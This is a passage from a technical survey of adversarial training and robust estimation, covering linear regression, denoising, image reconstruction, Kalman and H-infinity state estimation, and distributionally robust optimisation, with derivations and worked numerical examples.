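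If the noise is normal and the inputs are bounded, a radius of order $\sqrt{(\log p)/n}$ is large enough with high probability, where $p$ is the number of coefficients. Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, use a radius of this order when $p$ exceeds $n$ but only $s$ of the true coefficients are nonzero. They assume that $X$ does not nearly erase any coefficient vector concentrated on $s$ entries, and prove that

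$$\frac1n\big\|X(\hat\beta-\beta_0)\big\|_2^2\quad\text{is of order}\quad\frac{s\log p}{n}.$$

This is the minimax rate, up to a logarithmic factor, over all vectors with $s$ nonzero coefficients. The lasso and the square-root lasso reach the same rate. Ribeiro and colleagues' bound shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$, but it assumes neither sparsity nor this condition on $X$. Xie and Huo say they are the first to prove that adversarial training is minimax optimal in any sense.

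This theorem doesn't answer Peng and Yang's open question, which concerns error under attack with a radius set by the attacker. The theorem concerns error on the unperturbed training inputs, with a radius that tends to zero as the sample grows.

*Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under $\ell_\infty$-Perturbation* (Xie and Huo, 2024) considers other rates of shrinkage, keeping the number of coefficients fixed and setting the radius to $\eta/n^\gamma$ for constants $\eta$ and $\gamma$. If $\gamma>1/2$, the radius shrinks so fast that adversarial training has the same limiting distribution as ordinary fitting. If $\gamma<1/2$, the estimate's distance to $\beta_0$ shrinks only like $n^{-\gamma}$, and a systematic bias dominates the random error. If $\gamma=1/2$, the bias and the random error shrink at the same rate. This is the only case in which the limiting distribution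 gives truly zero coefficients a positive probability of being estimated as exactly zero, and it does so for maximum-norm perturbations but not for Euclidean ones.

Even then, the probability of finding the right set of nonzero coefficients stays below some constant less than 1. To fix this, Xie and Huo first fit the model by ordinary means, then allow larger perturbations of the inputs whose estimated coefficients are small. This adaptive version finds the right set with probability tending to 1. In a simulation with 1,000 samples and ten coefficients, three of them nonzero, the estimate from plain adversarial training differed from the true coefficient vector by 0.242 with radius $n^{-1/3}$, by 0.050 with $n^{-1/2}$ and by 0.030 with $n^{-1}$. The adaptive version, with radius $n^{-2/3}$, differed by 0.025.

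For the plain method, the smallest radius gave the most accurate estimate of $\beta_0$. But a real attacker's radius does not shrink as the defender collects more data, and $\beta_0$ may no longer be the right target against an attacker with a fixed radius.

### The robust optimum for Gaussian inputs

Xing and colleagues work out the right target for Euclidean attacks when the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. They measure the error against the noiseless value $x^\top\beta_0$. By the dual-norm formula, the worst error at $x$ is $|x^\top(\beta-\beta_0)|+\delta\|\beta\|$. The first part is the absolute value of a normal variable with standard deviation $\|\beta-\beta_0\|_\Sigma$, where $\|v\|_\Sigma^2=v^\top\Sigma v$. Such an absolute value has mean $c=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ times the standard deviation, so the expected squared error is

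$$R_0(\beta,\delta)=\|\beta-\beta_0\|_\Sigma^2+2c\,\delta\,\|\beta-\beta_0\|_\Sigma\|\beta\|+\delta^2\|\beta\|^2 .$$

Its minimiser, the robust optimum, always has the form

$$\beta^*=(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma\beta_0 .$$

This is what ridge regression would return with unlimited data and penalty weight $\lambda$. The weight depends on $\delta$, $\Sigma$ and $\beta_0$ through an equation that usually has no closed solution, but its two extremes have simple boundaries:

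$$\delta_1=\frac{c\,\|\beta_0\|}{\|\beta_0\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}},\qquad \delta_2=\frac{\|\beta_0\|_{\Sigma^2}}{c\,\|\beta_0\|_\Sigma}.$$

Up to $\delta_1$ the true coefficients are optimal, and from $\delta_2$ onwards the best model ignores its input and predicts zero.

With identity covariance the whole solution fits on one line. The thresholds are $c\approx0.80$ and $1/c\approx1.25$, and the optimum is $a\beta_0$ for a shrinkage factor $a$ between 0 and 1. The risk of $a\beta_0$ is

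$$\big[(1-a)^2+2c\,\delta\,a(1-a)+\delta^2a^2\big]\,\|\beta_0\|^2 .$$

At $\delta=1$ the expression is symmetric in $a$ and $1-a$, and its minimum is at $a=1/2$. The risk there is $\tfrac{1+c}{2}\|\beta_0\|^2\approx0.90\|\beta_0\|^2$, compared with $1.00\|\beta_0\|^2$ for keeping $\beta_0$ or predicting zero. This small gain comes with a higher ordinary risk, which without an attack is $0.25\|\beta_0\|^2$ for the shrunken model and zero for $\beta_0$.

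The threshold $\delta_1$ arises for the same reason as the interpolation threshold $\bar\delta$. A small move away from $\beta_0$ raises the middle term by an amount proportional to $\delta$, while the smaller norm reduces the loss by an amount proportional to $\delta^2$.

A Euclidean attack of size 1.25 can make a hundred inputs useless, even though a Gaussian vector with 100 independent entries of variance 1 has a length of about 10. This is because the label depends only on the component of $x$ along $\beta_0$, which has standard deviation 1 however many inputs there are. The attacker can apply the whole perturbation in that direction.

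### Label noise in the training objective

$R_0$ leaves out label noise, but adversarial training cannot leave it out, because it sees only the noisy labels. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, give the corresponding risk for identity covariance and normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Without their scaling by $1/p$, it is

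$$\sigma^2+\|\beta-\beta_0\|^2+2c\,\delta\,\|\beta\|\sqrt{\sigma^2+\|\beta-\beta_0\|^2}+\delta^2\|\beta\|^2 .$$

With unlimited data, adversarial training minimises this expression rather than $R_0$. The noise adds a constant, but it also multiplies $\|\beta\|$ in the middle term, because an attacker who knows the label can push the prediction further in whichever direction the noise already makes it wrong. Smaller coefficients limit how far the attacker can push it.

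The resulting optimum is still a shrunken $\beta_0$, but no positive radius leaves $\beta_0$ unchanged any longer. At $\beta_0$, the slope of the risk with respect to the shrinkage factor is $2\delta^2\|\beta_0\|^2+2c\,\delta\,\sigma\|\beta_0\|$, which is positive for every $\delta>0$, so some shrinkage lowers the risk. The upper threshold also falls, from $1/c$ to $1/\big(c\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/\|\beta_0\|^2}\big)$.

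Suppose the noise is as strong as the signal, so that $\sigma=\|\beta_0\|$, and let $\delta=0.5$. The true coefficients minimize $R_0$, with risk $0.25\|\beta_0\|^2$. The training objective is smallest at about $0.52\beta_0$, where $R_0$ is about $0.50\|\beta_0\|^2$. Adversarial training with the attacker's radius therefore ends with about twice the smallest possible risk, and more data would not help. A smaller training radius would help because it shrinks the coefficients less, but choosing it well requires knowing $\sigma$ and $\|\beta_0\|$.

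Whether this is a failure depends on what the user wants to predict. If errors are measured against the noisy labels, $0.52\beta_0$ is the right answer, but a user estimating the underlying function under attack, as in Peng and Yang's version of the minimax problem, should prefer $\beta_0$.

### Lower bounds and a two-stage estimator

Knowing the robust optimum for each $\beta_0$ and $\Sigma$ still leaves the problem of estimating it from $n$ samples. Xing and colleagues bound the squared distance $\mathbb{E}\|\hat\beta-\beta^*\|^2$ that any method must suffer for the least favourable truth and radius. If $\|\beta_0\|\le R$ and the problem has no further structure, it is at least of order

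$$\max\Big(\frac{p\,\sigma^2}{n},\ \frac{p\,R^2}{n}\Big).$$

If only $s$ coefficients of $\beta_0$ are nonzero, and the covariance between inputs $i$ and $j$ fades as $|i-j|$ grows, at a speed set by a parameter $\alpha$, the bound drops to order

$$\max\Big(\frac{s\,\sigma^2\,(1+\log(p/s))}{n},\ R^2\,n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+1)}\Big).$$

In each bound, the first term comes from estimating $\beta_0$ from noisy labels, and the second comes from estimating $\Sigma$. Only the second remains when there is no noise. With 10,000 samples and 1,000 coefficients, of which 10 are nonzero, the first term is $0.1\sigma^2$ in the bound that ignores sparsity and about $0.0056\sigma^2$ in the bound that uses it, so sparsity can make a large difference.

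Their estimator attains these rates by separating the two tasks. It first estimates $\beta_0$ and $\Sigma$ with standard methods, then plugs both estimates into the formula for $R_0$ and minimises the result. Least squares and the sample covariance matrix suffice in the dense case. In the sparse case, the lasso and a covariance estimator designed for fading correlations suffice if $p$ is large enough compared with $s$. The estimator does not use the training objective, and label noise affects the result only through the accuracy of the estimate of $\beta_0$.

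Plain adversarial training is not guaranteed to exploit sparsity in this way, and with Euclidean attacks and identity covariance it cannot. In that setting, rotating $\beta_0$ only rotates the problem and its solution, so adversarial training has the same error for a vector with one nonzero coefficient as for a vector of the same Euclidean norm with a thousand. Its rate for sparse vectors is therefore no better than its rate for dense ones. Maximum-norm training does favour sparse vectors, as Xie and Huo's rate shows, but it trains the model against maximum-norm attacks rather than Euclidean ones.

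Adding a sparsity penalty to the training objective may not solve the problem, because $\beta^*$ need not be sparse even when $\beta_0$ is. Suppose two inputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and $\beta_0=(1,0)$. For a radius of about 1, the robust optimum $\beta^*$ is roughly $(0.47,\,0.13)$. The second input is irrelevant to the label but correlated with the first, so giving it some weight recovers part of the signal in a direction that the attack on the first input doesn't cover. The two-stage method avoids this problem by assuming that $\beta_0$, rather than $\beta^*$, is sparse.

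Xing and colleagues tested the method with 300 coefficients, 10 of them nonzero, and 200 samples. At radius 1, the smallest possible risk was 0.78, and always predicting zero had risk 1.89. The lasso version of the two-stage estimator had risk 0.99 with the true covariance matrix and 1.14 with an estimated one. The least-squares version had risk 2.71 with the true covariance, worse than predicting zero, and 1.58 with the estimate. At radius 3, with estimated covariance, the two versions had nearly the same risk (1.69 and 1.70), because the robust optimum is so small at that radius that errors in $\beta_0$ matter little.

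Unlabelled inputs also help because they carry information about $\Sigma$, though none about $\beta_0$. Adding $n_1$ of them replaces $n$ with $n+n_1$ in the second term of each bound.

### Exact risk when data and coefficients grow together

Rates ignore constant factors, which can matter a lot when $n$ is only a few times $p$. Javanmard and colleagues compute the exact limiting risk of Euclidean adversarial training with identity covariance, as $n$ and $p$ grow in a fixed ratio. Their proof uses a comparison theorem for Gaussian processes to replace the random matrix of inputs with two random vectors, then reduces the problem to a min-max over five numbers. With $p=1{,}000$, the predictions closely matched the results of gradient descent.

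They compare adversarial training with the best possible trade-off between ordinary and adversarial risk, which is the lowest adversarial risk any coefficient vector can achieve at each level of ordinary risk, even if it is chosen with full knowledge of $\beta_0$. Adversarial training falls short of this trade-off when the ratio $n/p$ is fixed. The gap closes as the ratio grows, and adversarial training can approach any point on the best trade-off curve with a suitable training radius.

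Because of the rotation symmetry, the risk of adversarial training depends on $\beta_0$ only through its length. Its worst risk over all $\beta_0$ of a given length therefore equals its risk at any one of them, so it makes no difference here that adversarial training ignores the supremum over $\beta_0$. When $n/p$ is large, adversarial training comes close to the smallest adversarial risk possible even with $\beta_0$ known, so it is close to minimax over all $\beta_0$ of that length. This holds for the risk that includes label noise. A class containing only sparse $\beta_0$ would break the symmetry.

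The same formulas also give the ordinary risk, which is the risk without an attack. When there are fewer samples than coefficients, a small or moderate training radius lowers this risk because the penalty stabilizes the fit. At ten samples per coefficient, this benefit has almost vanished, and ordinary risk starts to rise at quite small radii. As $p/n$ increases, ordinary risk falls, rises to a peak, then falls again. When training involves no attack, the peak is at $p=n$, where exact fit first becomes possible. A larger training radius moves the peak to higher values of $p/n$. Ribeiro and colleagues' threshold $\bar\delta$ may explain this shift. In their simulations with Gaussian inputs, it grows with $p/n$, so a larger radius needs more coefficients per sample before exact fit becomes optimal.

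### Ordinary gradient descent and other norms

If the robust optimum is a shrunken version of $\beta_0$, perhaps a method with no attacker in it can find it. Gradient descent on the ordinary squared error starts at zero and moves towards $\beta_0$, so stopping it early also shrinks the coefficients. Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, study this idea with unlimited data. With very small steps, the coefficients at time $t$ are

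$$\beta(t)=(I-e^{-t\Sigma})\beta_0 .$$

For Euclidean attacks of any size, stopping gradient descent at a suitable time gives an adversarial risk within a factor of 1.69 of the minimum, because stopping at time $t$ acts much like a ridge penalty proportional to $1/t$. With identity covariance, the descent path consists of the vectors $a\beta_0$ with $a$ between 0 and 1, and stopping at the best time attains the minimum exactly. Running gradient descent to the end gives $\beta_0$, whose adversarial risk can be arbitrarily large under a strong attack.

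The result depends on the Euclidean norm, however. Scetbon and Dohmatob construct a two-input example in which the attacker can change one input far more easily than the other. Let the covariance be the identity and $\beta_0=(0.1,1)$, and let an attacker with radius 1 move the first input by up to 10, the second by up to 0.1, or both within the corresponding ellipse. Dropping the first input, which contributes little and is easy to attack, gives the coefficients $(0,1)$ and an adversarial risk of about 0.036. Gradient descent shrinks both coefficients by the same factor, so it cannot drop only the first, and its best risk along its path is about 0.91. Making the two inputs more unequal in the same way drives the ratio of the two risks to infinity. A similar failure can occur with maximum-norm attacks when the number of inputs is large.

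Giving each input its own learning rate repairs the example, provided that the rates suit the attack. Choosing them for a general norm is difficult, so Scetbon and Dohmatob propose a two-stage estimator of their own. After estimating $\beta_0$ and $\Sigma$, it minimises

$$\big(\|\beta-\beta_0\|_\Sigma+\delta\|\beta\|_*\big)^2$$

with the estimates in place of the true values. This differs from the noiseless adversarial risk only in having 1 where the risk has $c\approx0.80$ in the middle term, and it exceeds the risk by at most a factor of $2/(1+c)\approx1.11$. Apart from estimation error, the result is therefore within 11% of the smallest possible risk, for any norm. The identity-covariance example shows that the full 11% can occur. At $\delta=1$ with Euclidean attacks, the simplified objective has the same value for every shrinkage factor from 0 to 1. It cannot distinguish the best factor,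 with risk $0.90\|\beta_0\|^2$, from the worst, with risk $1.00\|\beta_0\|^2$.

For maximum-norm attacks on uncorrelated inputs, minimising the simplified objective shrinks each coefficient towards zero by an amount inversely proportional to its input's variance, and sets coefficients smaller in magnitude than that amount to zero. A defender facing this attacker does want sparse coefficients.

Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, a different paper with the same main title, go further and drop the middle term altogether. They minimise

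$$\|\beta-\beta_0\|_\Sigma^2+\delta^2\|\beta\|_*^2$$

and show that the result is within a constant factor of optimal for every norm and covariance matrix, with or without label noise. The factor is at most $1+c\approx1.80$, because the middle term is never more than $c$ times the sum of the other two. For Euclidean attacks this is ridge regression with the explicit penalty weight $\delta^2$, so it needs no equation for $\lambda$.

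With identity covariance and $\delta=0.5$, the rule gives $0.8\beta_0$. When the noise is as strong as the signal, this is a compromise between the true coefficients, which minimise the noiseless risk $R_0$, and the $0.52\beta_0$ that adversarial training approaches. The rule's noiseless risk is $0.33\|\beta_0\|^2$, compared with $0.25\|\beta_0\|^2$ for the true coefficients and $0.50\|\beta_0\|^2$ for adversarial training. Its risk against noisy labels is $1.85\|\beta_0\|^2$, only about 5% above the $1.76\|\beta_0\|^2$ that adversarial training attains with unlimited data.

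## Denoising and image reconstruction under bounded measurement error

In denoising and image reconstruction, the input to the model is a measurement, and the target is the signal that produced it. An attack on the input is then an error in the measurement, which makes the problem nearly the same as set-membership estimation. The task is to recover $x$ from

$$y=Ax+z+e,$$

where $A$ is a known matrix, $z$ is random noise, and $e$ can be any vector of Euclidean norm at most $\varepsilon$. The adversarial risk of a reconstruction rule $f$ is

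$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|e\|\le\varepsilon}\|f(Ax+z+e)-x\|^2\Big].$$

Set-membership estimation guards against the worst $x$ as well, whereas this risk averages over $x$ and over the noise.

The error enters through $y$, which affects how much it can change the reconstruction. Raj, Bresler and Li (2020), in *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, criticise earlier attacks on reconstruction networks for perturbing $x$ instead. If $A$ multiplies one coordinate by 0.01, an exact inverse multiplies it by 100. Shifting that coordinate of $x$ by 0.1 then changes the reconstruction by 0.1, but the same shift in $y$ changes it by 10.

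### The best linear denoiser

*Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering* (Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel, 2023) solves the denoising case, $A=I$. The signal is a Gaussian vector in a known $d$-dimensional subspace, and the noise is Gaussian in all $n$ dimensions. Projecting $y$ onto the subspace removes the noise outside it without affecting the signal.

The energy of a vector is its expected squared length. Choose units in which the signal has energy 1, and let $s^2$ be the energy of the noise that remains after projection. As $d$ grows, the best linear denoiser with a symmetric matrix projects $y$ onto the subspace and multiplies the result by

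$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+s^2}\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon s}{\sqrt{1+s^2-\varepsilon^2}}\right)$$

if $\varepsilon<1$, and by 0 otherwise.

The formula comes from a short calculation. Before the attack, the denoiser's error is $(\alpha-1)x+\alpha z_\parallel$, where $z_\parallel$ is the noise inside the subspace. The attacker adds $\alpha e$ to this error and does most damage by pointing $e$ in the same direction. In high dimensions the length of the error barely varies from one draw to the next, so the adversarial risk is

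$$\Big(\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2s^2}+\varepsilon\alpha\Big)^2,$$

and the formula for $\alpha$ minimises it. The expression under the root is the ordinary risk.

Let $s^2=0.16$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$, so that the attack has 9% of the signal's energy. Without an attack, the best factor is $1/1.16\approx0.862$, which gives an ordinary risk of 0.138. The attack nearly triples this denoiser's risk, to 0.397. The best factor under attack is 0.762, which lowers the adversarial risk only to 0.379 and raises the ordinary risk to 0.150.

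Without noise, the adversarial risk is $(1-\alpha+\varepsilon\alpha)^2$, and the best factor jumps from 1 to 0 at $\varepsilon=1$, as in linear regression on a single data point.

### Why nothing else does better

The harder part of the proof is to rule out matrices other than scaled projections, because the worst perturbation usually has no formula for them. Krainovic and colleagues first show that a matrix gains nothing by using the part of $y$ outside the subspace. They then replace the search over perturbations with a search over a single number. If $v$ is the error before the attack and $H$ is the denoiser's matrix, then

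$$\max_{\|e\|\le\varepsilon}\|v+He\|^2=\min_{\lambda\ge\sigma_{\max}^2}\Big[\lambda\varepsilon^2+v^\top\big(I-\tfrac1\lambda HH^\top\big)^{-1}v\Big],$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of $H$. The expected value of the right-hand side involves a convex function of the eigenvalues of $H$, and Gaussian signals and noise have the same distribution in every direction of the subspace. By Jensen's inequality (a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function), replacing all the eigenvalues by their average cannot raise the risk in the limit of large $d$. The result is a scaled projection.

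This theorem compares only linear denoisers, but nonlinear ones cannot do better in the same limit. Suppose that in the numerical example the attacker ignores the denoiser and always adds

$$e=-0.185\,x+0.591\,z_\parallel .$$

This vector has length close to 0.3. It weakens the signal to about 82% of its strength and amplifies the noise by 59%. The signal and the perturbed measurement are still jointly Gaussian, so the best response to this fixed attack, among all functions of the measurement, is linear, with multiplier 0.762 and risk 0.379. No denoiser can therefore have an adversarial risk below 0.379, and the scaled projection attains this bound.

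The scaled projection is also minimax over signals. Its risk depends only on the length of $x$ and grows with it, so its largest risk over all signals in the subspace of length at most 1 is again 0.379. Random Gaussian signals in high dimensions nearly all have length close to 1, and no rule has an average risk below 0.379 over them, so no rule can have a smaller maximum risk. Here the minimax estimator solves the adversarial training objective because the training distribution happens to be least favourable. The argument assumes unlimited data, many dimensions and signals spread evenly over the subspace, but real images are not spread evenly.

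### Random noise in place of an attacker

Jittering means adding fresh Gaussian noise to each measurement during training and minimising the ordinary squared error. In the subspace problem, jitter with energy $J$ inside the subspace raises the noise energy from $s^2$ to $s^2+J$, so the best factor becomes $1/(1+s^2+J)$. As $J$ grows, this factor falls continuously from its ordinary value towards 0 and must pass through the robust factor on the way. Krainovic and colleagues find that this happens at

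$$J=\frac{\varepsilon^2s^2+\varepsilon s\sqrt{1+s^2-\varepsilon^2}}{1-\varepsilon^2}.$$

Training with this much jitter gives the worst-case optimum without ever computing a worst case.

In the example, $J\approx0.152$, well above the attacker's energy of 0.09. The random noise needs more energy because it is nearly perpendicular to the existing error, whereas the attacker aligns the perturbation with that error. But the exact level is not critical, since jitter with energy 0.09 gives a factor of 0.80 and an adversarial risk of 0.381, compared with the optimal 0.379.

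Jittering succeeds here because symmetry leaves only one number to choose, the amount by which to shrink the estimate. Any other method that can adjust this amount would also work, including a penalty on the squared entries of $H$. The formula for $J$ requires the signal and noise energies. A user who doesn't know them has to train at several jitter levels and attack each resulting estimator, so the search for worst cases happens during tuning instead of training.

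### Measurements that weaken part of the signal

When $A$ weakens some parts of the signal more than others, as blurring does, a singular value decomposition splits the problem into separate directions. In direction $i$, the measurement multiplies the signal by a singular value $a_i$, and the reconstruction multiplies the measurement by a gain $g_i$. Jittering leads to the gains

$$g_i=\frac{a_i}{a_i^2+s^2+J},$$

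where $s^2$ is now the noise energy in the measured directions. Only $J$ is adjustable, and usually no value of $J$ gives the gains that are best under attack.

To see why, expand the squared error after a perturbation:

$$\|v+He\|^2=\|v\|^2+2v^\top He+\|He\|^2 .$$

The middle term averages to zero under random noise, but an attacker can make it large by pushing in the direction of the remaining error $v$. In denoising, $v$ is on average equally large in every direction of the subspace, so a higher jitter level compensates for the term that random noise averages out. With unequal singular values, $v$ is largest in the directions that $A$ weakens, and a high gain in those directions increases the error more under attack than under random noise.

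For instance, let half the directions have singular value 1 and the other half 0.2, with signal energy 1, $s^2=0.04$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$. For a large number of directions, the formulas of Krainovic and colleagues give the following values:

| Reconstruction | Gain where $a_i=1$ | Gain where $a_i=0.2$ | Adversarial risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 0.96 | 2.50 | 1.58 |
| Jittering at the best level | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
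| Conjectured optimum | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The undefended reconstruction does worse than returning zero, which has a risk of 1. Jittering removes most of the excess risk, but it has to give up some of the strong half of the signal to suppress the gain in the weak half.

The optimum is only a conjecture because the Jensen argument does not extend to unequal singular values. Krainovic and colleagues assume that in high dimensions one can take the minimum over $\lambda$ after averaging over signals and noise, instead of separately for each draw. To test this, they adversarially trained linear reconstructions of signals from a 50-dimensional subspace of a 100-dimensional space, using one operator whose singular values fall linearly and another whose values fall geometrically. The trained reconstructions had essentially the adversarial risk the formula predicted, and jittering was slightly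 worse.

Raj and colleagues solve the problem exactly for general $A$, but for a weaker attacker, who must use the same perturbation on every signal. The signals have mean zero, so the middle term again averages to zero, and the attacker does best by perturbing the direction with the largest gain. The optimal reconstruction inverts $A$ exactly in the strong directions and caps the gain at a common value in the weak ones. In the earlier example with a coordinate weakened to 0.01, the gain on that coordinate falls from 100 to about 2 when $\varepsilon=0.1$ and clean and perturbed errors have equal weight. In a test with 20-dimensional signals and ten measurements, the matrix of a trained linear network differed from the exact solution by 2.4% in Frobenius norm.

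### State estimation and the H-infinity filter

The Kalman filter estimates the changing state of a system, such as the position and velocity of an aircraft, from a series of noisy measurements. In *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021) stack the measurements from a window of time into one vector, which turns filtering into a linear reconstruction problem. They then let an attacker add an error of total norm $\varepsilon$ to that vector.

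The worst perturbation in this problem can be computed exactly, even though the inner maximisation is not convex. The computation reduces to a singular value decomposition of the estimator's matrix and a search for the root of an equation in one variable. The outer minimisation is convex, and as many training examples as needed can be generated from the system model. Gradient descent on random examples, with step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, therefore converges to the linear estimator with the lowest adversarial risk.

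Zhang and colleagues also bound how much an attack can raise the risk of a linear estimator with matrix $L$. If $v$ is its error before the attack, the increase lies between

$$2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\|L^\top v\|+\varepsilon^2\sigma_{\min}^2\quad\text{and}\quad 2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\|L^\top v\|+\varepsilon^2\sigma_{\max}^2,$$

where $\sigma_{\min}^2$ and $\sigma_{\max}^2$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $L^\top L$. The bounds coincide when all the gains are equal, as they are for the scaled projection inside its subspace. For the ordinary denoiser with factor 0.862, the first term is about 0.192 and the second 0.067, so about three quarters of the damage comes from the attacker's ability to line up the perturbation with the existing error.

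The size of the increase depends on observability, which measures how strongly the state affects the measurements. If two quite different states produce almost the same measurements, the filter needs a high gain to distinguish them, and that gain also amplifies the attack. In simulations of a rotating two-dimensional state with only one coordinate measured, both the ordinary and the adversarial risk rose as observability fell, and the trade-off between them became steeper.

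Control engineers already had a worst-case alternative to the Kalman filter, the H-infinity filter, which makes no assumption about the distribution of the disturbances. It minimises the largest possible ratio of estimation-error energy to disturbance energy. A mixed filter minimises the average error, like the Kalman filter, while keeping that ratio below a chosen limit. The adversarial filter combines random noise and bounded error differently, because its attacker sees the noise before choosing the error to add.

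Zhang and colleagues compared the four filters on one simulated system. With Gaussian noise alone, the Kalman filter was the most accurate. When they added a slow sinusoidal drift to the sensor, the adversarial filter was much more accurate than the Kalman and H-infinity filters, and slightly more accurate than the mixed filter, whose limit they had tuned to this test. The drift had a norm of about 2.2 over ten measurements, well above the adversarial filter's budget of 0.75. The filter therefore succeeded beyond the attacks it was designed for, although a sine wave is far from a worst case.

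They also trained a small neural network with two layers of ten units and found roughly the same trade-off between ordinary and adversarial risk as for linear estimators. For the network, they had to approximate the worst perturbation with 100 gradient steps, so its true adversarial risk may be higher than measured.

### Bounds for nonlinear reconstructions

More recent work often limits how far the distribution of the measurements may shift, instead of limiting each error separately. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (2026), by van Maarschalkerwaart, Mukherjee and colleagues, lets an adversary move the measurements while leaving the signals fixed, provided that the mean squared shift is at most $\rho^2$. The worst risk of a reconstruction $f$ is then at most

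$$\big(\sqrt{R_0(f)}+\rho\,L_f\big)^2,$$

where $R_0$ is the ordinary risk and $L_f$ is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which $f$ can magnify a change in the measurement. For the scaled projection, $L_f=\alpha$, and with $\rho=\varepsilon$ the bound equals the adversarial risk in the denoising problem. Letting the attacker divide a shared budget among the measurements makes no difference there, because the errors all have nearly the same length and an equal division is the most harmful.

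The bound also holds for neural networks, but it may be far above the true worst-case risk, because a network's largest gain may occur at measurements that rarely arise or in directions where the error is small. If the adversary can also move the signals, $\sqrt{1+L_f^2}$ replaces $L_f$, which matters most for reconstructions with low gain.

*Perturbation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization for Inverse Problems* (2025) includes an example in which the adversary can choose only the variance of Gaussian measurement noise, up to a limit. The risk of a linear reconstruction grows with that variance, so the worst choice is the largest one allowed, and training against this adversary is the same as jittering at that fixed level. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust State Estimation via System Level Synthesis* (2026) applies a distributionally robust approach to state estimation.

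### Experiments with image networks

Krainovic and colleagues trained U-nets, a standard convolutional network for image processing, on three tasks. For denoising and deconvolution (removing blur), they used about 34,000 training crops of 128 by 128 pixels from ImageNet photographs. For accelerated MRI, in which the network reconstructs knee images from a quarter of the usual scanner measurements, they used about 31,000 training slices. They compared ordinary training, jittering and adversarial training on each task. They found perturbations with projected gradient ascent, the same method as PGD but with Euclidean steps. The perturbations had up to 30% of the measurement's energy for photographs and up to 3% for MRI.

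For denoising, the jittered networks were about as robust as the adversarially trained ones and had lower ordinary risk. The difference in risk shows that the U-nets had learned different functions, although the two methods give the same denoiser in the linear theory. For deconvolution and MRI, jittering made the networks much more robust than ordinary training did, but adversarial training made them even more robust, in line with the theory for general $A$.

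Two other predictions held for denoising. When the attack had more energy than the signal, the adversarially trained U-net returned zero, like the optimal linear denoiser. Krainovic and colleagues found the best jitter levels by attacking networks trained at many levels. The best levels closely followed the formula if one treats the photographs as lying in a subspace with 32,000 of the 49,152 possible dimensions. In the linear model, a penalty on squared weights gives the same result as jittering, but this equivalence failed for U-nets, which were less robust and less accurate when trained with the penalty.

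On the denoising task, adversarial training took 9.7 GPU hours, even with only three gradient steps per attack, while jittering and ordinary training each took 3.0. Against strong attacks, the jittered networks tended to produce smoother images with less detail.

Nobody knows the lowest possible adversarial risk for these photographs and scans, so the experiments can rank the three methods but cannot measure how far each one is from the optimum.

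Jittering was less reliable in the experiments of Guan and Davenport (2024). *SGD Jittering* tested networks that alternate between learned steps and steps that use the known matrix $A$. It used the same kind of MRI data and also tested the networks on seismic deconvolution, which recovers the boundaries between underground layers from reflected waves. The paper also proposed SGD jittering, a variant that adds noise at every step of the reconstruction instead of to the measurement. The scores below are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, where higher is better and an increase of 10 means a tenfold reduction in squared error.

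| Training method | Seismic, clean | Seismic, attacked | MRI, clean | MRI, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 34.64 | 28.85 | 28.21 | 25.68 |
| Adversarial | 33.50 | 30.27 | 27.68 | 27.17 |
| Jittering | 32.92 | 30.10 | 28.18 | 25.05 |
| SGD jittering | 35.10 | 29.89 | 28.22 | 26.77 |

On the seismic task, jittering gave almost the same protection as adversarial training. On MRI, the jittered network was less robust than one with no defence, whereas Krainovic and colleagues had found a clear benefit for their U-nets. Adversarial training scored highest under attack on both tasks. Its squared error on attacked MRI scans was roughly 30% lower than that of ordinary training.

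Adversarial training did less well on unfamiliar images. On knee scans with a type of tumour absent from the training data, it scored 27.74 decibels, compared with 29.92 for ordinary training. It also failed to recover an extra faint layer in seismic data. Guan and Davenport explain this with a noiseless example in which $A$ is invertible. The perturbed measurement $Ax+e$ is then also the exact measurement of a different signal, $x+A^{-1}e$. A network that has learned to ignore $e$ will also ignore a real detail that changes the measurement in the same way.

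## Perturbed training data, outliers and shifts of the data distribution

In the denoising and filtering problems, the training examples were clean and the errors came later. Robust statistics mostly studies data that are already corrupt when the statistician receives them. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that this difference in timing leads to opposite kinds of estimator.

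If the data distribution may shift after the fit, a cautious statistician prepares for the worst shift. Write $\hat P_n$ for the distribution that gives each of the $n$ data points probability $1/n$, and $\mathcal B$ for a set of distributions near it. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal B}\ \mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta)].$$

If the damage has already happened, the statistician can try to undo it by looking for a nearby distribution that the model fits well. The inner maximum then becomes a minimum:

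$$\min_\theta\ \min_{Q\in\mathcal B}\ \mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta)].$$

A survey, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), notes that this optimistic version recovers many estimators from robust statistics.

For the ten measurements used earlier, nine equal to 1 and one equal to 1,001, let $\mathcal B$ contain every distribution that results from deleting one point. With squared error, the optimistic fit deletes the outlier and returns 1. The pessimistic fit minimizes the worst-case error, which occurs when an ordinary point is deleted, and returns about 112. That is further from 1 than the mean of all ten, 101. Adversarial training is a pessimistic method, so there is no reason to expect it to remove outliers.

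### Separate perturbations as one shift of the distribution

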